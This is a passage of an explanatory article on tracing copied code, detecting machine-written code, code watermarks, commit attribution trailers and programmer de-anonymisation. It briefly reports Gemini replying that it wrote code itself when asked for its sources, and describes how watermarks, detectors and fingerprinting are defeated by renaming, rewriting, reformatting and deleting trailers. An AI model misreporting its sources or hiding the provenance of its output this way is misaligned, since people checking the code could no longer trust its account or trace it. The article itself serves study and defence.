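3. **Keep the smallest hash in each window.** A window is w consecutive hashes, and it moves forward one hash at a time. If two hashes tie for smallest, keep the one further right.

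The researchers' example is a line from a pop song, which begins "adorunrunruna" once they have removed the spaces. With k = 5, those 13 characters contain nine runs: "adoru", "dorun", "orunr" and so on. Suppose their hashes are 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98 and 8. With w = 4, there are six windows:

| Window | Smallest hash | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17, the fourth hash | 17 |
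| 74, 42, 17, 98 | The same 17 | None |
| 42, 17, 98, 50 | The same 17 | None |
| 17, 98, 50, 17 | 17, the seventh hash | 17 |
| 98, 50, 17, 98 | The same 17 | None |
| 50, 17, 98, 8 | 8, the ninth hash | 8 |

The fingerprints are 17, 17 and 8. On random text, winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, where w is the window size, so a window of 100 keeps about 2%.

If two normalised files share a run of at least w + k − 1 characters, they must also share a fingerprint. A run that long produces w consecutive hashes, which fill a whole window. The choice of which hash to keep depends only on the window's contents, so both files keep the same one. In the example, the guarantee begins at 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 characters.

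Simpler rules give no such guarantee. If a program kept every tenth hash, inserting one character at the top of a file would shift the hashes after it and change which ones are kept. Keeping only hashes divisible by 50 would avoid this problem but can leave long gaps. Schleimer and colleagues found more than 29,900 consecutive characters of web text without such a hash.

To escape winnowing, a copier has to change something in every stretch of w + k − 1 characters. Moving functions around or adding new code between them isn't enough. Renaming the variables works only if the first step leaves names in place. Rewriting every statement works, and so does translating the program into another language, which a model can now do in seconds. Winnowing also can't detect functional memorisation, because the text differs from the original.

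If k is too small, the method matches common idioms everywhere, and if it is too large, the method misses short copies. A teacher can also give MOSS the code that came with the assignment so that it ignores matches with that code.

In years of running MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues had no reports of false positives, by which they meant hash collisions, where different text happens to give the same number. Two students may still have written the same lines independently. Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity* warns teachers that MOSS scores are not proof of plagiarism and that a person has to look at the code.

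### Searching billions of files

MOSS looks up fingerprints in an index that lists the files containing each one. These lists grow with the collection, so each search takes longer. Gurioli and colleagues found that a collection ten times as large took about 11 times as long to search. The slowdown hardly matters for a class of 300 students, but it does for a code model's training data, which can contain billions of files.

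Their HybridSourceTracker, published in May 2026, narrows the search before it compares any fingerprints. A model with 300 million weights turns each file into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers trained it to give a fragment a vector close to that of the file it came from. A database links each vector to some of its neighbours, so a search can move quickly towards the closest ones without checking them all. It returns 100 candidates, and the program ranks them by comparing their fingerprints with those of the fragment. If A and B are the two sets of fingerprints, the score is

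J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the share of all the fingerprints that the two have in common.

Gurioli and colleagues took 10 million files from The Stack v2, a public training set, and kept a tenth of them for testing. They cut fragments from the test files and searched for the file each had come from, in collections of up to 100,000. In about half of the searches they first renamed some of the words in the fragment. A search scored 1 if the right file came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. These are the average scores for the largest collection:

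| Length of fragment | Average number of lines | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 2.2 | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| 240 tokens | 19.4 | 95.4% | 98.2% |
| 480 tokens | 30.6 | 97.8% | 99.3% |

Ana's function has 20 lines, so a search for an exact copy of it would nearly always put her file first. When the copied code is only one or two lines long, the hybrid does worse than winnowing alone, because the vector search often leaves the right file out of the 100 candidates.

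These scores are probably higher than the system would achieve in practice. Every fragment came from a file in the collection, so there was always a right answer, and none of the fragments was real model output. The renaming was also mild. Only words that occurred more than twice could change, and each had a one in five chance of changing. The test covered only Type 1 and Type 2 clones, so it doesn't show what happens when a model adds or removes a statement.

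A collection of a billion files would also be 10,000 times as large as the biggest one they searched, with far more near-matches that could rank above the true source. They projected that a vector search of that collection would still take less than a second, but did not project how accurate it would be.

The winnowing baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Gurioli and colleagues kept only 16 bits of each hash, which allows 65,536 different values, so unrelated passages must often have shared a value. Schleimer and colleagues had used 64 bits for half a million web pages to avoid this.

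An older tool, OLMoTrace, searches a full training set of 4.6 trillion tokens for exact runs of text in about 4.5 seconds, which is fast enough to be usable. But renamed variables break up those runs, and in Gurioli's test OLMoTrace scored 44.3% on 60-token fragments, about half the hybrid's score. The comparison appears to favour the hybrid, because the OLMoTrace figures are for renamed fragments only, whereas about half of the fragments behind the hybrid's scores were unchanged.

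### Searching the web for a likely origin

If the training data isn't available, a tool can search the web instead. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for GitHub Copilot that does this. It asks a language model with web search for pages related to a piece of code, extracts the code from those pages and discards any page whose code isn't similar enough. It then looks for a licence in the repository or on the page. For some sites it applies a fixed rule, such as assigning version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licence to everything on Stack Overflow.

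The researchers tested the tool on code that Copilot had written for 201 tasks in Java and Python. The search returned 541 links, and they judged 43 of them, covering 37 tasks, to be highly relevant to the code. The similarity check removed most of the others. At the strictest setting for copied passages, every link the tool displayed was good. But nobody knows how many true sources it missed, because there is no list of generated snippets and their real origins to test it against.

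CodeGenLink found a licence for 240 of the 541 links, and 223 of those were correct. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials with no clear licence. Even a correctly identified page licence can still mislead the user, because some Stack Overflow contributors copied their answers from projects under other licences. Older Stack Overflow answers are also under earlier versions of the Creative Commons licence.

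### Do chatbots cite real sources for their code?

Some chatbots provide links alongside the code they write. In *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini and Bing Copilot, a Microsoft search assistant (not GitHub Copilot). They chose programming tasks that already had a solution published on the web, and excluded answers so simple that similar code could appear by chance. Two people checked each of the 1,520 links.

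Bing Copilot gave at least one link to code that resembled its own for 115 of 175 tasks, while Gemini did so for only 11 of 173. Many of Bing Copilot's links led to code in the wrong programming language or to pages without any code, including dozens on the picture site Getty Images. For 44 tasks, more than one of its links contained similar code, so the user would still have to work out which came first and whether any of them was the source.

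When the researchers asked Gemini for its sources, it often replied that it had written the code itself. The researchers believe that both assistants search for links after writing the code, so the model may never have trained on the linked page. Both assistants have changed a great deal since the study.

### Filters and references in coding assistants

Companies that sell coding assistants also check the output for matches. Copilot has had a filter for matches of 150 characters, not counting spaces, since June 2022, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). A match that long would fill five or six lines the length of the one from Ana's function. GitHub (2023) then introduced code referencing, which lets users accept a matching suggestion and see which repositories contain the code and under what licences.

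GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. This figure doesn't measure copying, because the filter also catches code that anyone would write. GitHub tells users to test referencing by asking for FizzBuzz, a standard beginners' exercise. A sample log lists two repositories with matching code, one under the GPL and one with no licence that GitHub could identify, but nothing suggests that either was the source.

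The check has several blind spots:

- It covers only public repositories on GitHub, so it misses private code and code on other sites.
- GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so it lacks the newest code and may link to files that have since disappeared.
- In an editor, Copilot gives references only for suggestions that the user accepts unchanged. It doesn't check code that the user wrote or edited.

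Coding agents are a further exception. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent does not block matching code, even if a company has turned on the setting to do so. It writes the code and records a link in the session log, so the company learns about the match only if somebody reads the log. Agents also now write much longer pieces of code than the suggestions for which GitHub designed the filter.

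Amazon has two such tools. AWS's *Using code references* describes a log in Amazon Q Developer that is on by default in most editors. Kiro's *Code references* explains that references are off by default in Kiro, a newer tool, and that a company's administrator can disable them for everyone. Amazon doesn't give a threshold for either tool. It describes a reference as information about the source the tool "used to generate a recommendation", but a resemblance can't show that the tool used that source.

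Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* promises a citation when the assistant "directly quotes at length" from another source, but doesn't say how long that is. If several pages have the same content, Google's *Generative Code Assistance* says it will try to cite a popular one. Ben's copy of Ana's function might be the most popular, and the citation would then lead a careful user to the wrong licence.

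### Which copy came first?

A search for Dev's function might find Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's files. The oldest is a reasonable guess at the original, but the dates can be wrong. A commit takes its date from the computer it was made on, and anyone can change that date. If Ana had moved her project from another site without its history, Ben's copy would look older than hers. The original may also be in a private repository, or its author may have deleted it.

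Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria started, makes this easier to investigate. It collects public code and its history from GitHub and many other sites, and keeps them even if the original repository disappears. It also records the date of each visit to a repository. Editing a commit can't change that date, so the record is good evidence that the code was public by then. But it can't show that the code was new at the time, and the archive began collecting only in the mid-2010s.

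The archive gives every file, folder and commit an identifier calculated from its contents. An exact copy of Ana's file has the same identifier in any repository, so the archive can list where it has found that file. Dev's renamed function would match nothing, so a tool such as HybridSourceTracker would have to find Ana's file first.

Someone could then use the identifier to look up the file's history. The Stack v2 stores the archive's identifiers with each file, along with the repository's name, the commit dates and any licences that a scanner detected. Gurioli and colleagues say that this information is enough to trace a result to its authors without collecting more data. This works only if the search has found the original rather than a copy such as Chloe's. CodeCommons, a project that Software Heritage hosts, aims to attach such information to code used for training.

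### What makes a match convincing?

Even if Ana's file is the original, the model may have learned the code from Ben's or Chloe's copy, or produced it without memorising any of them. The supposed source may even be the copy. The model can't have learned from a file published after its training ended, and that file may itself be machine-generated. Bifolco and colleagues acknowledge that CodeGenLink doesn't show which of two matching pieces a model wrote.

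Arbitrary details shared by two pieces of code are more persuasive evidence of copying than a high similarity score. In one test, Bing Copilot's code contained the address of a page on GeeksforGeeks, a programming tutorial site, and one of the links Copilot gave led to an identical snippet there. A programmer working independently would have had little reason to include that address. In another test, a clone detector matched an entire generated Java snippet to code on a linked page, but reviewers rejected the link because the names, values and comments differed.

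A failed search doesn't prove that the model wrote the code independently. The source may be missing from the index, or the model may have reworded it. For example, JPlag's low similarity score for chardet 7 can't show how much Claude's training on the old version influenced the new code.

### Who can search the training data?

To establish that a model was trained on Ana's file, someone has to search the training data. In 2021 GitHub could compare Copilot's suggestions with the code used to train it, but an outsider could not have repeated the test. Copilot's current filter doesn't settle the question either, because it checks suggestions against an index of public repositories, which isn't a list of the code a model was trained on. Copilot now offers models from several companies, and GitHub may not have access to the training data for all of them.

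A few developers do publish theirs:

| Training data | Models | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The data for OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | OLMo | Download the data, or trace a model's output with OLMoTrace |
| The Stack v2, from the BigCode project | StarCoder2 | Obtain the files after accepting Software Heritage and Inria's terms, and follow the identifiers to the archive |
| *Common Corpus* | Any model whose developer used it | Download the data and follow the links to the original code on GitHub |

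OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training data for their leading models, which write far more of the world's code than open models do. Gurioli and colleagues argue that no method can attribute a model's output after the fact if its training data is secret. This is true if attribution means showing what the model learned from, but a web search can still find Ana's file and her licence. That may be all Dev's employer needs to comply with the licence or replace the function.

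They suggest that a developer who won't release the training data could at least let people search an index of it. Winnowing would suit this, since a company could store fingerprints and answer queries without handing over any files. Ana could then submit her function and find out whether the training data contained a close match. A company fighting copyright claims has a reason not to offer this, because every match it reported could become evidence against it.

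Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission adopted in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. They must name large public datasets and the websites from which they took the most material, generally the top 10% by volume. They must also describe, in broader terms, licensed data, users' data and data generated by other models.

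Ana could therefore learn from a summary that a company had collected code from GitHub, but not which repositories or files. The summary would help her most if it named a public dataset such as The Stack v2, where she could look for her function. If the company had gathered the code itself, she would know only that her file might be in the training data. To find out more, she would probably have to sue and ask the court to order disclosure.

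## Can one tell whether a person or a machine wrote the code?

Even a perfect match with Ana's file wouldn't show whether Dev had copied the function by hand or received it from a model. If nobody recorded how he got it, the code may contain clues. Models produce code with characteristic naming, layout and structure, and the company that runs a model can also hide a mark in its output.

### How detectors judge style

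The simplest detectors measure a few features of the code. Rashidi collected 528 samples for 31 tasks, such as hashing a password. People had posted 117 of the samples on Stack Overflow, and nine models had written the rest. A classifier told the two groups apart with 93% accuracy, compared with 78% for always guessing "model". It was right 48% of the time when identifying which of seven models had written a sample.

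The most useful clues were the length of the sample, the number of imports and whether it contained any functions. These may reflect where the samples came from more than whether a person or a machine wrote them. People on Stack Overflow often post only the lines that answer a question, whereas Rashidi asked the models for complete solutions.

Other detectors use the probabilities that a language model gives to each token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained one version of a small code model on machine-written files and another on human-written files. For each token in a new file, they calculate

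s = log p(machine) − log p(human)

where the two values of p are the probabilities that the two versions give to that token. If these are 0.6 and 0.3, s is log 2, or about 0.69, which points towards a machine. A closing bracket that both versions expect scores close to zero. The average of s over all the tokens gives a score for the file.

Averaging token scores over a whole file can hide a small contribution from a model. Suppose human-written tokens score −0.1 on average and machine-written tokens score 0.4. If a model wrote 50 of a file's 1,000 tokens, the file's average is −0.075, hardly different from the −0.1 of a purely human file. The team therefore also scored blocks of 8 or 16 lines.

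With the threshold set so that it would falsely flag 1% of human-written files, the best version of the detector caught an average of 48% of the files that contained machine-generated code. It did well on files that models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had written from a description, and equally well with four models absent from its training data. It did much worse when a model had only filled gaps in a person's file.

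Of 19,445 files from repositories that predate 2022, the detector wrongly flagged only 0.55–0.81% as machine-generated. A detector can therefore avoid flagging most ordinary human code, if its users accept that it will miss about half of the machine-generated code.

### Unfamiliar code and deliberate disguise

Many detectors work well on code like their training data and badly on other code. Researchers often measure their performance with F1. For machine-written code, F1 combines the share of that code a detector finds with the share of the code it flags that is in fact machine-written. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for human-written code, and a perfect detector scores 100.

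Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a detector on short solutions to algorithm problems, 91% of them in Python. Its macro F1 was 99.3 on similar code but 84.5 on a test that added other languages and kinds of program. In that test, it caught 93.8% of the machine-written samples but also flagged 24% of the human-written ones. The researchers blame one false alarm, a two-line function that sorted a list and returned half of it, on the function's unusually concise style.

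Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AICD Bench*. The detectors they trained averaged 63 for familiar languages and kinds of program, 42 when only the language was new, and 20 when only the kind of program was new. Over the whole test, all of these detectors scored lower than random guessing, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model with no special training for the task, scored 62.

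In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) also tested whether general models could tell human code from machine-written code. With a simple prompt, GPT-5-mini was right 76–96% of the time, depending on which tool had generated the code. But its F1 score for human code fell to 25–40 when Djire told it to consider the code's wording and purpose first. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 71% of the time when the machine-written samples came from ChatGPT, but only 33% of the time when they came from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. The test had just 18 programming problems, so these figures are rough.

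Two specialised detectors labelled almost everything in Djire's test as machine-written. Djire concludes that detectors become outdated as newer models appear, but the code came from tools about as old as the detectors, including ChatGPT and StarCoder, so age is a poor explanation. The detectors probably failed because the programs differed from the ones the detectors' developers had used.

None of these tests involved someone determined to escape detection. *Droid* (2025) tested existing detectors on machine-generated code deliberately made to look human-written, and found most of them "almost entirely unusable".

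### Recognising an agent's commits

A commit offers more evidence than a snippet because it also has a message. *Agent or Human?* collected 7.8 million commits and removed the labels that identified coding agents. Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be machine-made 86% of the time. It relied mostly on the messages, since a typical Claude Code message had 73 words and a typical human one had 10. A detector that saw only the code changes scored 72%. For Claude Code commits, another detector fell from 79% to 54%, close to chance, when the researchers compared commits with messages and changes of similar size.

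Asking the agent for short messages would therefore remove much of the evidence. Human messages have also grown longer since 2021, so the difference in length is less useful.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.2 for identifying which of five agents wrote a pull request. This is easier than telling whether a person or a machine wrote it, because the pull request is known to come from one of the five. When *Agent or Human?* left Claude Code out of the training data, a detector with a threshold chosen for other agents found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

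### How many flags are wrong?

Suppose a course receives 1,000 programs, and a model wrote 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of the machine-written programs and wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It flags 90 machine-written programs and 45 human-written ones, so a third of the 135 resulting accusations would be false. If a model had written only 10 of the programs, the detector would flag 9 correctly and about 50 wrongly.

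In general, if π is the share of programs that a model wrote, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human programs that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The next table applies the error rates from two of the experiments to the same 1,000 programs:

| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
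|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Chauhan and Nur | about 94 | 216 | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues | about 48 | 9 | 16% |

In *Agent or Human?*, agents had written 59 of every 1,000 commits. The best detector flagged about 88 per 1,000 as written by agents, but people had written about 59 of those.

A teacher also checks the same student many times. With a 5% false alarm rate, a student who honestly completes ten assignments has a 40% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student with an unusual style is likely to trigger the detector repeatedly. A second detector may not clear that student either. Orel and colleagues found human-written samples that all their detectors misclassified, but no machine-written samples that all of them misclassified.

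The same detector can be more useful for estimating the machine-written share of a large set of programs. If it is known to flag 90% of machine-written programs and 5% of human-written ones, and it flags 13.5% of the set, the true share is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%. Daniotti and colleagues estimated the machine-written share of Python functions on GitHub without judging individual programmers. But such an estimate will also be wrong if the error rates change with the kind of code.

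### False accusations

The best-known false accusations concern essays. In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades when it answered yes. The university later said that it had cleared several students and that one had admitted using ChatGPT. The chatbot had no record of what it had written for other people, so its answers were almost worthless as evidence.

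*Agent or Human?* describes a dispute in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files, saying it was probably machine-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the available evidence doesn't show who was right.

A student can usually contest an accusation. A teacher who doubts that a student wrote a program can ask the student to explain or change it in person. A good answer shows that the student understands the code, though not that the student wrote it. Understanding may matter more to the course. A student who can't explain the program hasn't shown that understanding, whether the code came from a model or a friend.

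Job applicants are more exposed because an employer who screens take-home tests with a detector can reject someone without mentioning the flag, giving them no chance to answer it. Experienced programmers may write unusually concise code, like the function that Chauhan and Nur's detector flagged. Chauhan and Nur say that a person must review the result before anyone makes an important decision, but this will help only if the reviewer looks for other evidence instead of deferring to the score. A short live exercise would be a fairer test for applicants whose work looks suspicious.

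### Why code carries watermarks poorly

A watermark makes a model's output easier to recognise by changing how the model writes. In one common method, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the possible next tokens into two halves, called green and red. The division changes at every step. The software slightly raises the probability of the green tokens before it picks one. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate

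z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

where g is the number of green tokens and T the total. Unmarked text has about as many green tokens as red ones, so its z is usually close to zero.

This works well in prose, where many words could come next. If 80% of the tokens in a 200-token text are green, g is 160 and z is 8.5, which is far too high to be due to chance. In code, the language's rules and the names already in use determine many of the tokens. Suppose the model has a choice for only 50 of the 200. If it picks green tokens for 40 of those 50, and about 75 of the other 150 are green by chance, g is 115 and z is 2.1. About one unmarked program in 50 would score at least as high.

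A method called SWEET marks and counts only the tokens where the model has several plausible options. In the example, 40 of those 50 tokens are green, which gives a z-score of 4.2. Only about one unmarked program in 80,000 would score that high. But whoever checks the code must work out which tokens to count, usually by running the original model again. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) instead trains a smaller model to estimate which tokens qualify.

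Other methods hide the mark in choices between equivalent pieces of code, such as `total += x` and `total = total + x`. A series of these choices can encode a number that identifies the model.

Ordinary editing damages many watermarks. If Dev renames a variable, the new name may split into a different number of tokens, and the checker then no longer divides the tokens as the model did, as *MATRIX* (2026) explains. In *RoCoMark* (2026), all four watermarks tested became harder to detect as more variables changed. The size of the effect varies between watermarks. When *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) replaced half of the variable names, its own watermark, RoSeMary, still ranked marked code above unmarked code more than 93% of the time, while SWEET's score fell by 21 percentage points.

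Many projects run a formatter, a program that standardises spacing and line breaks, which unintentionally erases any mark hidden in the layout. *MATRIX* does not use the layout, so reformatting has no effect on its mark. Comments are prose, so they give a watermark more room than the code around them, but Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *CODE ACROSTIC* that anyone can delete them without changing what the program does. Asking a different model to rewrite the whole program is a stronger attack, and *RoCoMark* found that the attack's success depends on which model does the rewriting.

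A watermark still has an advantage over style analysis, because the checker can calculate the chance of a false alarm without knowing how a particular person writes. But a missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote the code, which may come from a model whose operator never added one.

### Records made at the time of writing

The most direct evidence is a record that the tool makes as it works. Many coding agents add a trailer to their commits, but the defaults differ:

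| Tool | What it adds by default | Can the user remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A co-author trailer that names the model | Yes, or replace it with other text |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent | A co-author trailer | Yes |
| Cursor's editor and command-line agents | A "Made-with" trailer | Yes |
| Cursor's cloud agents | A co-author trailer | Not when Cursor described the setting in 2026 |
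| Copilot in the editor VS Code | Nothing, after a brief change in 2026 | Not applicable |

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used Claude Code's trailers to find 7.8 million public commits over 13 months. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) explains that an empty setting turns off OpenAI's trailer. The details about Cursor come from a reply in its forum thread *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*. In another thread, *Attribution settings not working*, a user still found trailers in commits after trying to turn them off, and was told that each Cursor product has its own switch.

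Squashing a pull request can also lose its trailers, and code pasted from a chat window never had any. *Agent or Human?* notes that 5% of 6,618 pull requests that researchers had labelled as human contained an agent's identifier.

A trailer can also be false. In March, GitHub (2026) announced co-author labels for VS Code, off by default. According to It's FOSS, Microsoft switched them on in April without telling users. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that the editor then listed Copilot as a co-author even on commits where nobody had used it. One developer, quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, worried about appearing to use a tool that an employer hadn't approved. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, but the false labels remained in projects' histories. 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS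 code* records one project's attempt to correct such a commit.

Logs contain more detail than trailers and can include the prompts, the model's output and the files it read, as Blanchard's transcripts did for chardet. But a log normally covers only one tool, and it often stays on the programmer's computer, where they can delete it. A log of keystrokes can show that a student typed a program gradually, but the student may have copied it from another screen.

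A signed statement is harder to alter. The tool's operator could sign a digest of each change together with the model's name and the date, much as a build service does for a package. *Agent or Human?* recommends signed records that survive when code is later edited or commits are combined. This is difficult because any edit changes the digest. The signature would still prove what the tool had produced, but someone would have to compare that output with the final code. A missing signature would not prove that a person wrote the code.

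### Unmasking programmers

Better style analysis could harm people who publish code anonymously. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used a classifier to identify a program's author from its word choice, layout and abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the program's parts fit together. They used solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming contest, by 1,600 people with nine solutions each. The classifier identified the authors of solutions it had not seen with 94% accuracy.

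Common tools that disguise code by renaming variables and removing comments did little to hide the author, because they left the structure unchanged. Programmers were easier to identify when they were more skilled or were solving harder problems.

Later researchers showed that the risk extends beyond contests and readable code. Caliskan and colleagues reported in 2018 that they could identify the author of a compiled program with up to 96% accuracy among 100 candidates and 83% among 600. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber and colleagues studied small code fragments by 106 contributors to open-source projects and identified the author of a single fragment about 73% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when they combined enough fragments from one account, so the person behind an anonymous account becomes easier to identify as the account publishes more code.

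These tests had a known list of suspects and always included the right one. An investigator who searches all of GitHub has neither advantage. If a method wrongly matched 0.1% of a million accounts, it would produce 1,000 false suspects. People can also disguise their style. Quiring and colleagues automatically rewrote programs by 204 programmers without changing what the programs did, and the accuracy of two attribution methods fell from over 88% to about 1%. They could also imitate another programmer's style, so a match might implicate an innocent person. Anyone could probably disguise their code in a similar way with a language model.

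Some programmers have good reason to stay anonymous. A government may want to find out who wrote a tool that evades censorship, and an employee may contribute to a project that their employer dislikes. Saeed Malekpour, a web developer who lived in Canada, wrote a program for uploading photographs. Iran arrested him in 2008 because a pornographic site used the program, and a court sentenced him to death, although he said he had not known about the site. By his supporters' account, his name in the program led the authorities to him. Iran later reduced the sentence, and he returned to Canada in 2019. Style analysis could expose a programmer even if they had left their name out of the code.

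Investigators could use the same methods to look for someone like Jia Tan, the unidentified person or group behind the xz backdoor. That would be a benefit, but the methods work equally well for police trying to find a dissident, and the inventors can't choose who uses them.

### Can voluntary records replace detection?

A record that names only the tool avoids most of this harm. If an anonymous contributor's commit credits Claude Code, readers learn how the code was made but nothing about the contributor. Contributors also know what they are disclosing. A detailed log is riskier, particularly if an AI company keeps it under a customer's account, because a court order or a leak could connect it to a person.

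People who want to deceive will leave the record out. A student who submits a model's program as original work will delete the trailer, and an attacker can invent a human author. A project or course that relied only on voluntary records would therefore miss the users it most wanted to find.

Detectors also do badly against people who try to deceive them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on academic abstracts and found that they caught fewer than 4% of machine-written versions after these had been run through software to make them seem more human. The *Droid* results suggest that the same is true of code, though it may not be. Detectors mostly catch people who haven't tried to hide their use of AI, and many of those people would have disclosed it if there were no penalty. Replacing voluntary records with detectors would therefore do little to catch determined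 cheats and would lead to false accusations.

Where deception would do serious harm, a check that doesn't depend on the code's style is better. A university can hold supervised exams, and a software project can confirm the identity of people who publish its releases. *Agent or Human?* suggests that its detectors could still help maintainers decide which commits to review first. A false alarm then wastes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

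### When both wrote it

Whether a person or a machine wrote the code often has no correct answer. A programmer might write a function and ask a model to rename its variables, accept a model's function and rewrite half of it, or design the program in detail and have an agent write all the code. *Agent or Human?* cites a study in which people or tools further changed 45.1% of Claude Code's accepted pull requests before the project merged them.

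Developers of detectors disagree about how much a model must contribute before they label a work as AI. Xu and colleagues count a file as AI-involved if a model wrote any part of it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), a study of prose, counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even where the edit changed about 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Two detectors can therefore give opposite answers about the same work and each be correct by its own definition.

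Adding a "hybrid" category helps only a little. The best detector in *AICD Bench* recognised 39% of the hybrid samples and labelled another 58% as entirely machine-written. A student who had used a model in a permitted way could therefore appear to have done none of the work.

More specific questions are easier to answer and more useful. A teacher can ask whether a student used only the help that the course allows, and a reviewer can ask whether anyone has read the code. To register copyright, Dev's employer needs to know which expression Dev contributed. A record of who did what would help answer all of these questions, but a percentage from a detector would not.
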